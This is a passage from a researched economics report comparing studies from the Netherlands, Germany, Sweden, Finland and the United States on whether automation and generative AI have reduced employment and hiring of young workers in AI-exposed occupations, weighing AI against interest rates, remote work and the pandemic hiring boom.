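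The Dutch and German studies measured different things, which may explain why automation made incumbents more likely to leave in the Netherlands but more likely to stay in Germany. Bessen and colleagues studied many kinds of automation at individual Dutch firms over five years, whereas Dauth and colleagues studied industrial robots across whole German industries and regions over twenty. In both countries, the average loss for people already employed was small.

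### Compared with mass layoffs

Edin and colleagues report that the average loss from occupational decline is generally lower than the losses found in studies of mass layoffs, which typically look at firms that dismiss at least 30% of their established staff at once. They advise caution in comparing the figures. Bessen and colleagues find that Dutch workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs earned lower wages when they found new ones, but they see no strong sign of this when firms automated. In an earlier version, *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues add that automation displaces far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

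Studies of mass layoffs find larger losses than studies of declining occupations partly because they average over different people. Layoff studies follow people who lost their jobs, while studies of declining occupations include everyone who worked in them, including many who never lost a job. Suppose an occupation's members lose 4% of their career earnings on average. If the loss fell entirely on one member in ten, each of them would have lost 40%. The average loss can therefore be small even when the few who are dismissed suffer severe losses, like the telephone operators who found only lower-paid work.

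Slow decline probably still does less harm than mass layoffs. Edin and colleagues point out that when an occupation takes years or decades to shrink, retirements and reduced entry can account for some of the decline, and other workers can move to a new occupation. They can look for new work while still employed. After a mass layoff, hundreds of people with similar skills may look for work in the same town in the same month, and local businesses lose customers. The advantages of slow decline depend on workers having time to adjust, and Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning could take them away.

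Reduced hiring protects people already in an occupation but harms those who would have entered it, and the incumbents' earnings records don't show that harm. The long-run studies begin with people who already had a job, in 1985 in Sweden, 2000 in the United States and 2007 in Norway. Their averages therefore leave out people who entered the job market later, such as a Swedish school-leaver who trained as a typist in 1990 and never found a typing job.

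## Payroll and tax records: hiring and departures in jobs exposed to AI

Monthly payroll and tax records list everyone an employer pays, including the newcomers whom the long-run registers leave out, so economists can use them to count both hires and departures. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several groups of economists have used such records to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little. The records do not show which employers use AI, so these comparisons depend on how the economists score each occupation's exposure to AI.

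### How economists score exposure

The best-known score, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), starts from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. As Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, explain, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Most studies give half weight to tasks that would also need specialised software built around the model:

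exposure = share of tasks exposed to a language model alone + 0.5 × share exposed only with extra software

Suppose a paralegal has 20 equally important tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for six of them, and specialised software could do so for another eight. Tasks in the second group count half as much, so the paralegal's score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. These studies use a version of the score in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated the tasks.

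An occupation with a high score may not shrink, since demand for its work may grow. The score also measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) instead measured actual use by matching millions of conversations with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to the same list of tasks. They separated automation, in which Claude does the task with little human input, from augmentation, in which a person and the model work on it together. Their measure covers only one company's users and misses many occupations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen could apply it to 79% of Finnish workers, compared with 99% for the score by Eloundou and colleagues.

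Swedish economists use a third index, which maps what AI systems can do on standard tests to the work of each occupation. Writers, statisticians, economists and software developers are near the top, and roofers, miners and professional athletes are near the bottom. On this index, 85% of Swedish occupations fall in the same quarter of the ranking as they do on the one by Eloundou and colleagues. On any of these measures, exposed work is mostly office and professional work. It differs from work like roofing in many ways besides exposure to AI, which complicates every comparison between more and less exposed occupations.

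### Young Americans in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing more than 26 million American workers. The paper's main sample covers firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Large firms and exposed occupations make up more of the sample than of the American economy.

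The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. There was no sign of widespread job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

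The 19% decline is relative to less exposed jobs, so it could exaggerate the number of jobs that disappeared. If young people who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs instead, they lowered employment in the exposed jobs and raised it in the jobs used for comparison. In November 2022, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of jobs. Employment in those groups then fell 11%, which removed about 6% of the age group's jobs, and growth elsewhere restored about 4%. Overall, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 1.9%.

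The figures also compare different people. In the 43 months between the two dates, about nine in ten of those who were 22 to 25 at the start would have turned 26. Many may still have the same job but now count in an older group. The 11% fall therefore measures the drop in the number of young people in these jobs, not the share of young workers who lost theirs. Workers soon age out of a four-year group and must be replaced, so reduced hiring affects it much sooner than the whole occupation.

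Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups, about as much as in less exposed work. The gap among young workers has continued to widen, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Many articles quote a 16% decline from an earlier version of the study, but that figure was adjusted for events at each firm, so the difference between it and the 19% figure does not show a trend.

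### Fewer recruits, and fewer departures too

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated hiring and separation rates for each age group and level of exposure to AI. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for all ages, in exposed and less exposed occupations alike. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If AI had led employers to dismiss many juniors, separation rates should have risen in exposed occupations, or at least fallen less. Hiring rates in the two groups of occupations were similar before 2022 and diverged afterward.

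Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, also found in official US records of employers and their staff that employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell mainly because hiring dropped. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, as new graduates do, rather than to layoffs.

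Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that hiring and departure rates depend on each other. Suppose a group of employers has 1,000 young workers, hires 400 a year and loses 400. If departures then fall to 330 and hires to 290, the number of young workers falls by 40. Hiring has dropped by 110, but 70 of that is because fewer people left and needed replacing. In a weak labour market, where fewer people leave, hiring would have slowed even if employers had replaced everyone who left.

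A fall in departures does not prove that layoffs fell. Suppose 320 of the original 400 departures in the example were resignations and 80 were layoffs. If resignations fell to 210 and layoffs rose to 120, total departures would still fall to 330. Resignations have become less common in the United States since 2022, so this is possible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. The ADP records rule out an increase in layoffs large enough to outweigh the fall in resignations, but not a smaller increase.

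A general hiring slowdown might also hurt exposed occupations more, even without AI. These jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. If employers stop hiring, a 23-year-old who has worked in a warehouse since leaving school keeps that job, while a new graduate of the same age has not yet been hired. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between exposed and less exposed jobs in occupations that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. In both cases, the two kinds of job differ less in how much they depend on new recruits.

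### Where AI does the work and where it assists

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Claude data to test whether the type of AI use mattered. The table shows how much employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in occupations where each kind of use was one standard deviation more common. The calculation controls for the other kind of use and for overall Claude use.

| Age | Automation | Augmentation |
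|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8%* | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6%* | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4%* |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people handed tasks over to Claude, but not where they worked on tasks with it. With usage data from later releases, the estimate for automation among the youngest was −8.4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this age pattern their most direct evidence of how AI affects jobs. It is a correlation, however, and the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, well after the decline began, so some firms may have hired fewer juniors first and then given the juniors' tasks to AI.

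Falling separations suggest that young workers lose out mostly because employers waited for people to leave or move up and then did not replace them. This counts against the idea that AI simply replaced what beginners know. Employers may have kept their existing juniors because someone with a year's experience already knows things that a new graduate does not. The hiring and dismissal costs described earlier could also have led employers to keep them.

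Pay changed very little. Young workers' average pay can be misleading when hiring falls, because the remaining staff have been there longer and earn more, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at new recruits and at people who stayed with the same firm. Young recruits' starting pay was not obviously related to exposure. For people who stayed, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages.

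Either starting salaries are slow to change, or a shortage of applicants raised them about as much as weaker demand for beginners lowered them. The data may also miss some of the adjustment because they cover only base salaries, not the bonuses, commissions and shares that matter most in highly paid exposed occupations.

There is some evidence that young people respond to AI when choosing occupations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe a Swiss study by Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2025), which found that after ChatGPT's release young people searched much less for apprenticeships that require strong language and cognitive skills. Employers signed about as many contracts as before, but the quality of applicants fell in highly exposed occupations such as commercial work. Reduced entry can therefore begin partly with applicants, which payroll records alone would not show.

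### Earlier trends and college degrees

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused. The pandemic is one reason for that caution, since exposed occupations did unusually well when people could do much of the work at home. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom, which leaves about 17 points to explain. The boom was over by November 2022, but the relative decline continued for more than three years after that, so a return to normal cannot account for all of it.

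Education makes a larger difference. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduate with non-graduate work. The table shows the estimated change since November 2022, in percentage points, in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. The last column also adjusts for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

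| Firms in the sample | No adjustment | Adjusted for share of graduates | Adjusted for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the records since 2018 | −18 | −9 | −8 |
| In the records since 2021 | −19 | −6 | −5 |

The unadjusted estimates are clearly distinguishable from zero. Of the adjusted estimates, only the −9 is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Adjusting for either remote work or interest rates alone changes the estimates much less.

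Whether the adjusted or unadjusted column is more accurate depends on why graduates' jobs were affected. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that universities teach, the share of graduates is a rough measure of exposure, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. If graduates did badly for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The adjusted figures still suggest a decline, but it is at most half as large, and chance could more easily explain it.

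The ADP sample may also overstate the national trend. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in a large official survey. However, the two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services.

### Sweden: comparing jobs within the same employer

Some of the American gap could arise because young people in exposed occupations work for different firms from other young people, and those firms did badly. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by using the monthly declarations that every Swedish employer files with the tax authority to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest, within the same employer and month. If an insurance company freezes all hiring and ends up with fewer young programmers and young cleaners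 alike, the estimate does not change. It changes only if the number of young programmers falls relative to young cleaners.

By the first half of 2025, employment had changed as follows in the most exposed quarter, relative to other occupations at the same employer and to the first half of 2022:

| Age | Relative change |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −5.5% |
| 26–30 | −4.9% |
| 31–34 | −1.3% |
| 35–40 | −0.9% |
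| 41–49 | −0.4% |
| 50 and over | +1.3% |

The decline among the youngest workers does not appear until the first half of 2024, when it is 2.9%. The estimates for 2023 are slightly positive. The increase among people over 50 may have nothing to do with AI, because their employment in exposed occupations was already rising before 2022, and that trend alone would have produced a larger gain.

In an article for ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues divide the decline in employment into changes in hires and separations. For 22- to 25-year-olds, separations changed about a quarter as much as hires, but the article does not state whether they rose or fell. Reduced hiring accounts for about four-fifths of the decline if separations rose, and for more than the whole decline if they fell, because fewer separations would have offset part of the drop in hiring.

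Swedish law generally requires employers to lay off the most recent recruits first. Lodefalk and colleagues point out that this "last in, first out" principle limits dismissals of existing staff, which gives firms a reason to slow hiring instead. Because the rule protects recent recruits least, large layoffs in exposed occupations should have sharply raised separations among the young. Those separations changed little, which suggests that firms did not lay off many people and mostly left posts empty when people moved on.

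Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, young women's employment in exposed occupations fell by 1.6%, compared with 0.7% for young men. About two-fifths of the difference arises because young women more often work in the most exposed jobs, such as payroll administration and customer service. The rest is less certain, because young men's employment also fell in less exposed jobs, which makes their decline in exposed jobs look smaller. The average decline was also steeper for young women in the American data.

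### Missing occupations in the Swedish data

The Swedish estimate has a serious weakness because it lacks current data on occupations for 2024 and 2025, the years in which the decline in young people's employment appears. Employers' tax declarations do not record occupations, which come from a separate annual register, and the researchers' version of that register ends in 2023. For the later years they used each person's last known occupation. The share of workers with no known occupation rose from about 10% up to 2023 to 15% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, and many of these workers had just entered the labour market.

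Lodefalk and colleagues found no sign that occupation data were missing more often for exposed work. They also note that only 13% of young people who entered the labour market in 2023 went into the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with 28% of all workers. If later entrants were similar, leaving them out should not distort the comparison much.

But some young people are recorded in the wrong occupation rather than none. A student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 still counts as a shop worker. Such errors probably make the decline look larger, because they move a recruit from the exposed group to the less exposed group, although Lodefalk and colleagues argue that they would make it look smaller. Swedes typically graduate in their late twenties, so the same error could affect workers aged 26 to 30, the only other age group with a large decline. Recruits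 are also more likely than leavers to have a missing or outdated occupation, which could exaggerate the role of hiring.

Another problem works in the opposite direction, making declines at small employers look smaller than they were. Most employers had no young workers in a given exposure group and month, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. An employer that went from one young programmer to none then appears to have lost half its young programmers instead of all of them. The 5.5% figure is therefore only a rough estimate of the decline, and complete occupational data could change it considerably.

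### Job adverts fell before ChatGPT

In Sweden, the effect of AI can also be separated from that of higher interest rates, which discourage firms from expanding, because the central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk and colleagues examined 4.6 million adverts from the country's largest recruitment site to see whether vacancies began to fall after the first rate rise or only after ChatGPT's release.

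Job adverts began to fall after the first interest rate rise, in both exposed and less exposed occupations. They fell by about 12% more in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the rest. After ChatGPT's release, they fell by about a further 6% relative to other occupations, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This suggests that interest rates caused most of the general decline in vacancies.

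The test's result depends on which occupations count as exposed. When Lodefalk and colleagues replaced their own exposure index with the score by Eloundou and colleagues, the relative decline was only about 2% after the rate rise, but about 9% and statistically significant after ChatGPT. Neither decline remained significant once they allowed exposed occupations to follow their own trends. The central bank also kept raising rates until September 2023, so the effects of interest rates and ChatGPT can be cleanly separated only in the first seven months.

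A job advert also does not show whom the employer hires. A firm that used to advertise for a programmer and hire a graduate may now place the same advert and hire someone with five years' experience. This may be why young people's employment fell in exposed occupations after 2023 without a clear additional fall in adverts.

### Finland: no gap

Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated Brynjolfsson and colleagues' American analysis with Finnish tax records, using the same exposure scores and following the original methods as closely as they could. Their data cover nearly all private-sector employees, about 1.3 million a month, up to September 2025.

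They found no comparable effect. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds stayed near its October 2022 level, apart from seasonal swings, regardless of the occupation's exposure to AI. Employment of 26- to 30-year-olds fell slightly, but by similar amounts in the most and least exposed occupations. Within the same firm, young workers' employment had, if anything, grown in the more exposed jobs. The results were similar when they used the Claude data and looked only at automation.

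Pay did not diverge between jobs more and less exposed to AI either. The Finnish data cover all taxable earnings from employment, including bonuses, which the American data on base salaries leave out. The Finnish data show no sign that firms, at least in Finland, adjusted through bonuses instead of employment.

### Why the countries might differ

Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that dismissal law could explain the contrast between Finland and the United States. Among rich countries, the United States has the weakest dismissal law and Finland is close to the average, so they argue that Finnish firms may rely on hiring freezes, voluntary departures and retraining. But a hiring freeze would reduce the number of young workers, and they find no such reduction in exposed occupations. The American decline also came from reduced hiring, so it did not depend on the freedom to dismiss people.

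Sweden and Denmark do not fit this explanation either. Sweden protects existing staff but shows a decline. Denmark protects them relatively little, yet Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no effect on young workers' earnings or hours there when employers adopted chatbots. Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations did fall, but adoption by their workplaces does not explain it. Dismissal law may influence whether a firm cuts jobs by hiring less or by laying people off, but it does not seem to determine whether young workers in exposed occupations fall behind.

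Differences in AI use are not an obvious explanation either. The share of employed Finns who had recently used generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. In American surveys cited by Kauhanen and Rouvinen, use at work was 46% in mid-2025 and 36% in December. The survey questions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but Finland was not far behind. However, people who use AI equally often may use it differently, and general surveys do not measure how much work employers have handed over to it. For example, Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but mostly general-purpose tools for support work such as administration and sales. The French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor, 2026) judges that AI's effect on total employment is still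 relatively small.

Finns also start their careers later. Only about 20% of those who begin a bachelor's degree do so straight after school, compared with more than 90% in the United States. A Finnish 23-year-old is therefore more likely to be a student with a part-time job than a junior programmer. This could hide an effect of AI among 22- to 25-year-olds, but the effect should then appear among 26- to 30-year-olds, and exposure made no difference in that group. The end date of the Finnish data doesn't explain the difference between the two countries either, because the American gap was already 15% in July 2025.

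The contrast between Sweden and Finland is particularly hard to explain because the two countries have similar labour markets and good records. Lodefalk and colleagues adjusted the Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, used the Finnish study's preferred exposure score, and found almost the same decline. They suggest that employers' hiring practices may differ, or that vocational training may lead more young Finns into less exposed jobs. The missing occupations in the Swedish data may be a simpler explanation, and adjusting the mix of jobs would not correct for them.

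AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* reports on a Norwegian study by Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono with data going back to 2015, considerably further than most studies. They could not attribute the changes they found to AI, but they did see signs that it may become harder for young people to enter exposed occupations.

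## Is AI the cause of the hiring slowdown?

AI did not start the slowdown in American hiring. Berger (2026), in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, dates the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. AI could still explain why young people in jobs exposed to it have done worse than everyone else. But rising interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the spread of remote work in those years could each have hurt young office workers most.

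### Two recessions produced a similar gap

To check whether the gap is new, Meng and Chen used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, official US statistics on employment, hires and separations by industry and state. They calculated the difference between the change in employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of industries and the change for the same age group in other industries, then subtracted the same difference for people aged 35 to 44. This method, called a triple difference, cancels out a slump that affects all ages equally in exposed industries or young people equally in every industry.

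The table shows changes on a logarithmic scale, where −0.10 is a fall of roughly 10%. The recession columns include the aftermath of each recession, ending in early 2004 and early 2011. The recent column runs from the year before ChatGPT's release to the last quarter of 2025.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
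| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the recent period, young people in exposed industries fell 0.225 behind young people elsewhere, while older people in exposed industries fell 0.047 behind. The difference of 0.178 is a relative decline of about 16%.

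Generative AI cannot have caused the gaps in the two earlier recessions, so an ordinary downturn can produce one of this size. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions. Recently their employment rose slightly, though the estimate is imprecise and there may have been no change. That would fit AI replacing beginners but not experienced staff, and it would also fit employers who stopped recruiting but had no need to lay anyone off.

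The recent gap is unusual for a period without a recession. Meng and Chen calculated the same figure for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not overlap with the recession, and the middle 95% of results lay between −0.084 and +0.083.

They also shuffled the exposure scores among industries at random to see how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. It did so in about 0.2% of shuffles across all industries, but in 12% when they shuffled scores only within each broad sector. Much of the gap may therefore reflect trouble in whole sectors rather than exposure to AI. However, Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired*, which uses the same statistics, found lower youth employment and hiring in the more exposed industries within most sectors.

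### The household survey is less clear

Meng and Chen repeated the comparison by occupation with the Current Population Survey, which interviews households. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the triple difference was −0.127 compared with January–October 2022, a relative decline of about 12%. The number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed (+0.002). The relative decline came from employment growth among young people in other occupations and among older people in exposed ones.

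That result depends heavily on the method. The −0.127 comes from adding up workers nationwide, so large occupations and states count most. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the estimate shrank to −0.020, which chance could easily explain. The second method leaves out combinations in which the survey found no workers, so it could miss places where young people have disappeared from an occupation. But the industry statistics gave a similar result under both methods, which makes them the stronger evidence.

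The survey gap also appeared late. It was only −0.018 from November 2022 to June 2025, although the survey was probably too imprecise to detect a gap smaller than about 0.11. The gap in the industry statistics was also larger in late 2025, at about twice its average over the previous two and a half years.

Researchers can also use the survey to measure how often young people start jobs. In a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found that the monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level after ChatGPT's release. The estimate was barely statistically significant, and they found no such fall for older workers. They caution that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to education. Meng and Chen, using a different measure of exposure and later data,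 found that the rate at which young people without a job entered exposed occupations rose by 1% relative to older workers. The margin of error runs from a 28% fall to a 31% rise, so their result is consistent with a 14% fall.

### Jobs that start and end within a quarter

Whether the gap comes from reduced hiring or from more departures depends partly on how statisticians count very short jobs. Take an invented industry with 1,000 young workers at the start of a quarter:

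| | Earlier quarter | Later quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits still there when the quarter ends | 200 | 160 | −40 |
| Recruits who leave before the quarter ends | 60 | 100 | +40 |
| Departures among the original 1,000 | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| Net change in employment | 0 | −50 | −50 |

If every hire counts, hiring is 260 in both quarters and separations rise from 260 to 310, so separations seem to explain the whole decline. If only recruits who are still there at the end of the quarter count, hiring falls by 40 and separations rise by 10, so the fall in hiring explains four-fifths of the decline. The net change is the same under both counts because each job that starts and ends within the same quarter adds one hire and one separation.

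In Meng and Chen's figures, hiring accounts for about 19% of the net effect of hires and separations when short jobs are included, and about 62% when they are excluded. Tucker, who concluded that hiring was the main cause, excluded them. A rise in short jobs might mean employers are using more temporary staff. It could also come from the timing of hires, since a six-week job ends within the quarter if it begins in January but not if it begins in March.

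Hiring rates can also be misleading. Tucker found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but that their hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. The hiring rate is the number of hires divided by existing staff. If an employer goes from hiring 20 people a year with a staff of 100 to hiring 16 with a staff of 80, its hiring rate stays at 20% even though it hires four fewer people a year.

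### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame the hiring slowdown on the sharpest tightening of monetary policy in four decades. A firm that stops expanding needs fewer beginners. The Swedish data described earlier fit this explanation, since the number of job adverts began to fall before ChatGPT appeared.

AI-exposed jobs do not seem especially sensitive to interest rates, which weakens this explanation. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, are among the least exposed to AI. Tucker examined how industries responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that the exposed ones were not particularly sensitive. Tucker estimated that such changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, but not the rapid fall in hires.

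Meng and Chen are more cautious because they could not rule out interest rates. Their survey estimate barely changed when they removed the 20% of occupations most sensitive to interest rates (−0.120 instead of −0.127). But they had ranked occupations by how industries responded to rate changes between 2000 and 2019, and that ranking poorly predicted which industries lost jobs after 2022.

The pandemic boom is another possible explanation, because firms that hired too many people in 2021 would need fewer recruits later. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that technology firms expanded sharply in the early 2020s and have cut 0.7% of their jobs since 2023. But these firms employ only about one in ten young graduates, and Brynjolfsson reports that the gap in the American payroll data remains when they are excluded. Meng and Chen's estimate is also nearly as large when they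 compare recent employment with 2019 rather than the boom year of 2022 (−0.119), although it is then too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. Tucker found that hires fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. So few firms could hardly have changed hiring across whole industries within months, unless other employers hired less because of what they expected AI to do. It is easier to attribute the wider gap in 2025 to AI, because many more firms were using it by then, and the rate rises and the boom were years in the past.

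### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose that employers hire fewer beginners because colleagues who work from home find it harder to supervise and teach them. In their model, the value of a junior recruit to the firm is

(yearly surplus + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (r + λ + d),

where the surplus is what the junior contributes minus pay and supervision, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose a senior is worth $60,000 to the firm, r is 5% and d is 15%. In an office, a junior yields a surplus of $5,000 a year and λ is 30%, so the junior is worth $46,000. If remote work raises supervision costs by $3,000 and slows learning so that λ falls to 20%, the value drops to $35,000. A firm that compares the two kinds of recruit will then hire more seniors and fewer juniors.

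Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its adverts in 2021–22 that offered at least one day of remote or hybrid work. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both remote work and AI, and electricians near the bottom, so a study that measures only one can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

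The table shows how many more percentage points the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 where exposure was one standard deviation higher.

| | Each measure alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 |

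Most of AI's apparent effect disappears once remote work is taken into account, while the effect of remote work hardly changes. Firms that offered remote work in 2021–22 also shifted away from juniors more than similar firms that did not. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a separate study in which Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from AI exposure.

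This is the most serious challenge to the AI explanation, but it is not conclusive. The remote-work measure records what employers offered, whereas the AI measure predicts what the technology could do. Lambert and Schindler's simulations suggest that random errors in the AI measure could not produce their result. But systematic errors could if firms adopt AI fastest in jobs they have already moved online, because the remote-work measure would then pick up part of AI's effect. In the American payroll data, adjusting for remote work alone also made much less difference than adjusting for education.

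### A freeze on newcomers, with or without degrees

Employers may simply be hiring and dismissing few people, which makes it hard for anyone without a job to find one. Most of those people are young. Berger notes that the labour market has deteriorated for young people at every level of education. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) quotes a Cleveland Fed report of firms requiring approval to replace staff who left and "strategically using technology to limit hiring". Those firms seem to have used AI to manage with fewer recruits, but it may not be why they wanted fewer.

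A general hiring freeze should affect work that is more and less exposed to AI about equally. But *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that job-finding and job-switching rates fell more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption. Tucker also found that when ChatGPT appeared, backfilling dropped abruptly for young workers compared with older workers in the same industries.

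Graduates in general are also struggling. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers. This general weakness is probably not the whole problem, because field of study also matters. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates in the most AI-exposed fields initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

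If AI were making the hiring slowdown much worse, the class of 2026 should have had unusually high unemployment in the summer after graduating. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers, because graduates' unemployment always rises when they leave college. It found no spike, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Within 2026, they found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work. Unemployment is an incomplete test, since a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed.

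### Employers are rewriting jobs as well

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which tasks AI could substantially speed up. The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered.

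From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the kinds of jobs that are more exposed to AI. Another 39% came from adverts for the same kind of job listing tasks that were less exposed, and the rest came from the two changes combined. Higher interest rates could easily explain why firms seek fewer analysts, but not why they ask analysts to do different work.

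The results by seniority do not support a simple story of AI replacing beginners. Adverts for senior jobs changed earlier, and 71% of their decline in exposure came from a shift towards other kinds of job. For junior jobs, employers changed both the kinds of job they advertised and the tasks within them. However, the figures describe the average content of adverts and do not measure how many junior posts disappeared.

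### How much AI can explain

AI explains little of the general slowdown, which began before ChatGPT and affected workers of all ages, in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In an analysis of 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, and their method would have detected a relative increase of about one percentage point. But people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so neither result rules out an effect on them.

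Two different studies allow a rough estimate of AI's share of the additional decline among young people in exposed jobs. Between a quarter and a half of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data remains after the adjustments described earlier, chiefly for education. In Lambert and Schindler's data, about 30% of AI's apparent effect on the junior share of hires remains after adjusting for remote work. AI might therefore account for a quarter to a half of the additional decline. The true share could be higher, because these adjustments may remove some of AI's real effect. It could also be close to zero, because most of the adjusted estimates are not statistically significant and other causes may explain what is left. A larger share would become more plausible if the widening since mid-2025 continues while the effects of interest rates and the pandemic fade.

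To determine whether AI caused the hiring slowdown, researchers need more than better data on exposure. Meng and Chen call for employers' own records of recruitment, replacement and separation, and these would have to be linked to data on each employer's use of AI before it made those decisions. Lambert and Schindler add that the data must separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, for example by including employers that adopted AI but kept their staff in the office.

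## Firms that adopted AI: employment records and interviews

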